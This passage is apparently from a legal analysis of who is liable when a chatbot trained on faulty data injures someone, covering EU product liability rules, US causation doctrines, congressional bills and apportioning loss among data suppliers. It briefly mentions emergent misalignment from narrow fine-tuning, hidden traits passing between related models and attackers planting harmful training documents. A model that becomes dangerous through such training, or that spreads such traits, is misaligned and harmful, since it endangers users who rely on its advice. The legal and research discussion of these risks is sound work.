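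When the researchers swapped the roles, participants rated the human as more of a cause than they had rated an AI in the same role. In another version, participants considered the system's developer a strong cause despite its distance from the theft. Including the developer lowered the user's rating but not the AI's. A dataset provider therefore cannot rely on distance alone to protect it, even though people rated a language model as less of a cause than the tool that carried out the model's instructions.

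The experiments did not include a dataset provider, and participants knew from the story exactly what each party had done. Real jurors would have to work that out from disputed evidence, follow the judge's instructions on causation and reach a decision together. Those instructions may reduce the influence of intuition, but the results suggest that jurors could blame a provider that knowingly sold false medical advice more readily than a careless one, even if both datasets had the same measured effect.

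Jurors could also mistake an attribution score for the probability of causation. If an expert testifies that a dataset has a score of 30 per cent, some jurors may think there is a 30 per cent chance that the dataset caused the injury. Under Rule 403, a judge may exclude evidence if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs the evidence's probative value. An expert can reduce that danger by leaving out the score and reporting how often the retrained models gave dangerous answers.

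## Rules that lighten or replace proof of causation

A claimant who cannot afford attribution evidence, or cannot get a judge to admit it, may be able to rely on a rule that makes it unnecessary. Some rules let a court presume causation until the defendant disproves it, and others make taking data a wrong in itself. Most of these rules help an injured person far more against the company that built the chatbot than against the company that supplied its data.

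### The EU's new product liability law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 law and treats all software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet. Liability is strict, as in English product liability law. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

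If the health chatbot case arose in the EU, the patient could sue the software firm under these rules. A medical chatbot that recommends ibuprofen to someone on warfarin is very likely defective, and the patient would not have to prove how it became so. That means the patient would not need to prove the link from training data to behaviour that attribution measures. The firm also could not avoid liability by proving that the bad advice came from the general model, because a manufacturer is liable for defective components that it builds into its product.

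Under the law, only people can claim, not companies, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of private data. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) gives the example of a retailer that loses millions because an AI system underestimates Christmas demand. That retailer would have to rely on its contracts or on national negligence law.

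### Disclosure and presumptions

Under Article 9 of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must consider the defendant's trade secrets. The directive's recitals, opening explanatory paragraphs that guide courts but do not bind them, state that a defendant may have to create new documents by compiling or classifying evidence it already holds. A court could therefore order the software firm to list every training pair that mentions blood thinners. An order to retrain the chatbot without those pairs would go further, because it would require a new experiment. Article 9 covers only the parties to the case, so the patient could not use it to obtain records from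 a dataset provider that the patient had not sued.

If the firm fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the chatbot was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the chatbot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage. The recitals' example of a broken rule is a product without the logging that the law requires. These presumptions establish a defect, but the claimant still has to connect it to the injury.

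Article 10 requires courts to presume that connection in two situations. Once a defect is established, the court must presume causation if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. Stomach bleeding is a well-known danger of combining ibuprofen with warfarin, so the patient would probably benefit from this rule. The court must also presume a defect, causation or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving them, even after disclosure. The recitals mention machine learning as a possible source of such difficulty, and add that the claimant need not explain how the AI system works. The second presumption helps most in countries where courts normally demand a high degree of probability.

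The defendant can rebut every presumption. The firm might produce a log in which the chatbot gave a different answer, or medical evidence that an existing ulcer would have bled anyway. It could also deny that proof was excessively difficult, so better attribution methods might hurt some claimants. If the alleged defect was faulty training data, and an expert could cheaply repeat the fine-tuning without that data, a court would have less reason to presume anything. That argument is much weaker for a large pretrained model, which would be too expensive to retrain for a lawsuit.

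### Whether a dataset is a component

The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the finished product defective. A component can be any tangible or intangible item, raw material or related service that someone integrates into a product or connects to it. That definition seems broad enough to cover a dataset. The recitals give the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system as an example of a related service. A database of drug interactions that a chatbot consulted before each answer would be very similar.

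A dataset used only for training is a harder case. Under the recitals, information is not a product, and the rules should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result under the old law in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product just because it contained incorrect advice.

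The false statements about ibuprofen resemble the horseradish advice, but they are processed by software to make another product, not read by patients. The recitals also seem to allow for components that are not products in their own right, so the exclusion of information does not settle the question. The provider's best argument may be that training does not integrate a dataset into a chatbot. The firm delivers parameters, not question-and-answer pairs, so the dataset is more like a mould that stays in the factory. A claimant could reply that the parameters preserve what the chatbot learned from the pairs, including the error. A one-off sale of training text seems less likely to count as a component than a live feed, but the Court of Justice would have to decide.

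If a dataset does count as a component, attribution matters again, because the claimant would have to show that the faulty pairs made the chatbot defective. The presumptions in Article 10 do not clearly cover this step, since they concern the product's defect and the link from that defect to the damage. The experiment in which correcting all 400 faulty pairs cut dangerous answers from 60 in 100 to 5 would be strong evidence. The provider could still avoid liability by proving that the defect resulted from the chatbot's design or the firm's instructions, for example because the firm had asked for pairs without safety warnings.

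### When a fine-tuner becomes a manufacturer

The software firm is a manufacturer because it develops and sells the chatbot. The law is less clear about someone who changes a finished product, such as a clinic that trains the chatbot further on its own advice sheets. Under Article 8, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service counts as a manufacturer.

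Where product safety rules do not define a substantial modification, a change qualifies only if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk. Training the chatbot to recommend doses of anaesthetic would probably meet both conditions, while teaching it the clinic's opening hours would normally meet neither.

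Emergent misalignment complicates this test, because training on a narrow set of bad advice can make a model dangerous on unrelated subjects. A clinic could therefore create a new hazard without meaning to change the chatbot's purpose. The outcome might then depend on whether the software firm had foreseen this effect of fine-tuning in its risk assessment. If so, the clinic's change would apparently not be substantial, and the firm could remain the only manufacturer. A firm that had never considered the risk would find it easier to shift liability to the clinic.

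The original manufacturer also keeps control of a modification that it authorises or consents to. A developer that sells fine-tuning as a service may have consented to many of the changes its customers make. A developer that only publishes its model's parameters has a better argument that later changes are outside its control. The recitals support this argument by analogy, since they state that a manufacturer does not consent to the integration of other components merely by making it technically possible.

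A modifier has a defence if it proves that the defect concerns a part of the product that the modification did not affect. This is easy to prove when a car has new brakes and the defect is in its old engine, but fine-tuning can change every parameter in a model. The clinic would do better to compare the chatbot's behaviour before and after fine-tuning. If the chatbot answered the patient's question dangerously 60 times in 100 before and after, the defect probably predates the fine-tuning. The clinic has the burden of proof, so missing records would hurt the clinic, not the patient.

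Chatbots on sale before 9 December 2026 remain under the old law. According to the recitals, however, a substantial modification through an update or continuous learning counts as a new supply on the day it happens. A major retraining in 2027 could therefore bring an older chatbot under the new rules.

### National laws and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

A member state has to write an EU directive into national law before an injured person can rely on it to claim against a private company. The deadline for this directive is 9 December 2026. If a country missed the deadline, the patient would have to ask judges to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, or seek compensation from the state.

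National laws must otherwise offer the same level of protection, with a few exceptions. For example, a manufacturer normally has a defence if it proves that scientific knowledge at the time was not advanced enough to reveal the defect, but a state may keep rules that remove this defence or, for some products, introduce new ones. Whether a state has done so could decide a case about a form of misalignment that researchers had not yet discovered.

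In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. It was closer to what attribution measures, because a court could have presumed that a breach of a duty of care caused an AI system's output if the claimant proved that the defendant had committed the breach, that the breach had probably influenced the output, and that the output had caused the damage. For providers of high-risk systems, the relevant breaches included training on data that did not meet the quality criteria in the EU's AI Act. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it expected no agreement on the proposal, and later withdrew it. A patient who sues a dataset provider for negligence therefore still depends on each country's own rules of causation.

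### Two hunters and one drug

American courts sometimes shift the burden of proof when a claimant cannot tell which of several careless people caused an injury. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired at a quail and a pellet hit their companion, Charles Summers, in the eye. Both hunters had been careless, but nobody could tell whose gun had fired the pellet. The Supreme Court of California required each hunter to prove that he was not responsible. Neither could, so both were liable for the whole loss.

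This rule would suit a case in which the clinic used chatbots from two careless firms and kept no log of which one answered the patient. The patient could sue both firms, even though only one firm's chatbot gave the answer.

The rule is less suitable when two providers sold the same falsehood to one firm. The chatbot learned from both datasets, so there is no doubt about which provider was involved. Shifting the burden might achieve nothing, because each provider could meet it by retraining the chatbot without its own data and showing that the answer stayed the same. In the career-advice experiment, the supplier of a random fifth of the examples could have done this. To help the patient, a court would also have to change what the providers must disprove, for example by asking about the combined effect of their data.

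*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) concerned DES, a drug that doctors had prescribed to prevent miscarriage. Judith Sindell blamed it for a tumour she developed years after her mother had taken it. About 200 companies had made DES, and she could not identify which one had made her mother's pills. The California court would not apply *Summers*, because the company responsible might not have been among those she had sued. It held that if she sued the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market, each would pay in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it could not have made those pills. Over many such cases, each company would pay for roughly the harm its own pills had caused.

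Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* presents *Sindell* as one example of courts relaxing the rules of causation, which they often do when those rules would exclude a whole category of people with plausible claims. In practice, this has mattered most in asbestos cases.

Market share worked for DES because the pills were interchangeable, so a company's sales were a fair measure of the risk it created. Datasets are not interchangeable, since equal amounts of bad advice had very different effects in Paulo and colleagues' experiment. Under a market-share rule, a large provider that checked its data carefully could have to pay for a small provider's errors. *Sindell* would fit better if several vendors had resold identical copies of one faulty file and the firm had lost the invoice showing which vendor it bought from. Attribution could not distinguish between the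 copies, so market share might be the best measure available.

### A malfunction as evidence of carelessness

Ramakrishnan wants courts to adopt a malfunction doctrine in negligence cases. It would apply when a model does something that would be a serious wrong if a person did it, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide, or when it clearly violates a legitimate expectation of safety. A jury could then find the developer careless based on the malfunction alone.

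The best argument for the doctrine is that claimants may struggle to find experts. Many people who understand the most advanced models work or used to work for the leading developers, or depend on them for access. An attribution expert who needs a developer's model and data also depends on that developer for access.

The doctrine makes it easier to prove carelessness but not causation. If the developer failed to test a model properly, the claimant must still show that proper testing would have prevented the injury. Gabriel Weil, another law professor, considers this a reason to impose strict liability instead. Ramakrishnan replies that courts are already lenient about causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman died of a lung disease after doctors prescribed twice the maximum dose of a drug. The appeals court reasoned that if an act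 is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it.

This reasoning could also help the patient against the dataset provider. Selling false statements about ibuprofen is careless because a chatbot might repeat them, and this chatbot gave the same dangerous advice. The provider could respond with the experiment in which dangerous answers fell only from 60 to 55 in 100 when the errors that a reasonable check would have caught were removed. A careful measurement like this should carry more weight than a general inference.

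The malfunction doctrine would help a plaintiff less against the provider, because a chatbot's malfunction is mainly evidence about the company that built and tested it. Ramakrishnan also warns that any tort liability gives developers a reason not to investigate harm, since their findings could become evidence against them. A developer might therefore never run an attribution analysis. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that fail to look for harms and disclose them.

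### Shares modelled on pollution law

Hilbert suggests dividing a loss among the companies behind a model by borrowing from Superfund, the American law on cleaning up polluted land. Each company would be liable for its share of the harm unless it proved otherwise. This would prevent all the suppliers from avoiding liability by blaming one another, and would give the companies that hold the records a reason to produce them.

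Superfund itself is harsher, because each polluter can be liable for the entire clean-up unless it proves a reasonable basis for dividing the harm. That basis can be quite rough. In *Burlington Northern v. United States* (2009), two railway companies had owned 19 per cent of a polluted site, had leased it out for 45 per cent of the relevant period, and were connected with chemicals that accounted for about two thirds of the contamination. The trial judge multiplied the three figures to get about 6 per cent, then raised the result to 9 per cent to allow for error. The Supreme Court accepted the calculation. Repeated retraining experiments would measure each company's effect on an AI system's behaviour more directly.

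The main objection is that harmful data is much harder to define than hazardous waste. Regulators can list dangerous chemicals, but advice to take ibuprofen can be correct for one patient and dangerous for another. In Reddy and colleagues' experiment, the examples linked to unsafe behaviour even included arithmetic problems. Providers of useful data might face expensive disputes over tiny shares of liability and stop publishing. Congress exempted some parties that contributed very small volumes of waste from Superfund liability, but a similar exemption for data could let off an attacker who planted a few harmful documents.

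Hilbert also considers compensation funds that largely avoid arguments about causation. An American fund for vaccine injuries is financed by a tax on each dose. Roughly 60 per cent of its awards come through settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury. A similar fund could pay the patient without attribution evidence. But if every provider paid the same rate, a careful provider would have no financial advantage over a careless one.

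### A presumption based on a model's ancestry

*Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes a presumption for copyright cases. Developers increasingly train models on text or images that earlier models produced. After several generations of models, an output may not resemble the original author's work closely enough to prove copying, even if the first model was trained on that work illegally.

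Under Mukherjee and Chang's proposal, a court would first have to rule that training an earlier model infringed copyright. It would then presume that any later model derived mainly from that model's outputs or parameters was also tainted. The later developer could rebut the presumption by proving that its model had an independent and lawful origin, or that it had rebuilt the model or removed the infringing influence. Their strongest argument is that the developer can document its model's origins cheaply, while an author claiming infringement may be unable to trace them. The main objection is that the rule could suppress valuable new work that doesn't copy anything. Mukherjee and Chang cite a warning to this effect by Mark Lemley, a law professor, and argue that their version is narrow enough to avoid the problem.

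The proposal does not cover injuries, and ancestry alone would be weak evidence that a model had inherited a dangerous behaviour. In Cloud and colleagues' tests with animal preferences, hidden traits passed reliably only between models with the same or closely matched starting parameters. In an injury claim, a court would have better reason to order disclosure and testing because of a suspicious ancestry than to presume causation from it.

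### Bills in Congress

The proposals in Congress in autumn 2026 focused on AI developers and users, not dataset providers. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Hawley planned to hold AI companies liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Recklessness is usually harder to prove than negligence, so such a bill would not make causation or fault easier to prove in most injury cases. At a Senate hearing that week, the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to go further and adopt strict liability for developers.

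In September 2025, Hawley had already joined Senator Dick Durbin in introducing the AI LEAD Act, which would create a federal product liability claim for harm from AI systems. In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes the CLAIM Act as draft legislation.

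Another group of senators was negotiating a general duty of care. Under one option in Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The secretary could enforce this duty before anyone was injured, so there would be no need to prove causation. But *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also override state AI laws. If the final wording also overrode ordinary state negligence law, injured people could lose the flexible rules that Ramakrishnan relies on.

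### Wrongs that are complete before any output

In some claims, acquiring or using the data is itself the wrong. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training*, argue that copyright infringement is complete once a developer copies a work without permission. Filtering the outputs or making the model "unlearn" the work may limit the damages but cannot undo the infringement. On this view, a developer cannot escape liability by proving that its model's images would have been the same without a particular artist's work. The paper criticises an assumption it calls output equivalence, which is common among engineers: if a model behaves as though it had never been trained on the disputed data, the law should treat it that way.

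In June 2025, a federal judge in California held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay 1.5 billion dollars to settle the piracy claims, or about 3,000 dollars per book, regardless of how much any book had affected the model. The settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to *The Rio Times* in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). The ruling also weakens the broader argument of Utsunomiya and colleagues, which assumes that all unauthorised training on copyrighted works is infringement.

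Contract claims can work the same way. If a provider licenses a dataset for research only, a company breaks the contract as soon as it uses the data to train a commercial chatbot. Causation may still affect the amount of compensation, because an English court will usually award only a token sum for a breach that caused no loss. If the provider can claim a share of the chatbot's profits instead, attribution could help estimate how much the dataset contributed to those profits.

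These claims do not help the patient because they belong to the owner of the data or, as with the abuse images, to the person depicted. A developer that compensates authors for copying their work may still owe nothing to someone its chatbot injured.

### Dividing one loss among suppliers

Once one company has compensated the patient, the others may have to reimburse it. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects contracts to be the main way of allocating AI losses, according to Clyde & Co, who themselves expect clauses about training data to become more important. In the EU, a contract cannot reduce the patient's rights under the new law, but companies can generally agree among themselves who will bear the cost.

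Suppose the provider had promised to indemnify the software firm for losses caused by errors in the pairs. The firm could prove the errors by reading the pairs, but would need retraining or attribution to show that the errors had caused the chatbot's answer. The companies could avoid much of the dispute over causation by writing a test into the contract. For example, they could agree that the provider must pay if fine-tuning the model five times on corrected data cuts the average rate of dangerous answers by at least half.

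Without such an agreement, a court has to choose a rule. Suppose the patient lost €100,000, and assume for now that all the suppliers are legally responsible. The firm trained the chatbot on 50,000 purchased pairs containing 400 false statements, 30,000 forum posts containing 600, and 20,000 corrections from a pharmacist. In the earlier example with these three sources, the Shapley values were 23 dangerous answers for the pairs, 17 for the forum posts and −4 for the corrections. The original model gave 10 dangerous answers before fine-tuning.

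| Rule for dividing €100,000 (invented figures) | Dataset provider | Forum operator | Pharmacist | Developer of the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | €50,000 | €30,000 | €20,000 | – |
| Number of false statements | €40,000 | €60,000 | €0 | – |
| Shapley values as calculated | €63,889 | €47,222 | −€11,111 | – |
| Shapley values, with negative values set to zero | €57,500 | €42,500 | €0 | – |
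| The same, counting the original model's 10 dangerous answers | €46,000 | €34,000 | €0 | €20,000 |

Dividing the loss by volume makes the pharmacist pay a fifth of it for data that made the chatbot safer. Under the unadjusted Shapley values, the other suppliers would have to pay the pharmacist €11,111 on top of the patient's loss. Setting negative values to zero avoids both results. Counting false statements also spares the pharmacist, but makes the forum operator pay more than the provider, even though the forum posts had the smaller effect on the chatbot.

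None of these rules takes account of the software firm's own failure to check the data. If a court decided that the firm should bear half the loss, the provider's share under the fourth rule would fall from €57,500 to €28,750. The court must also leave out any supplier that is not legally responsible.

The methods also differ in cost. The firm can count training examples from its own files, but Shapley values for three sources require seven fine-tuned versions of the model, or 35 training runs if an expert repeats each version five times. That expense is reasonable for a small fine-tuning job and a loss of €100,000. With many more sources, the expert would have to estimate the values or group the sources. Counting the false statements that each supplier should have caught may then be more practical, and it has the advantage of reflecting fault.
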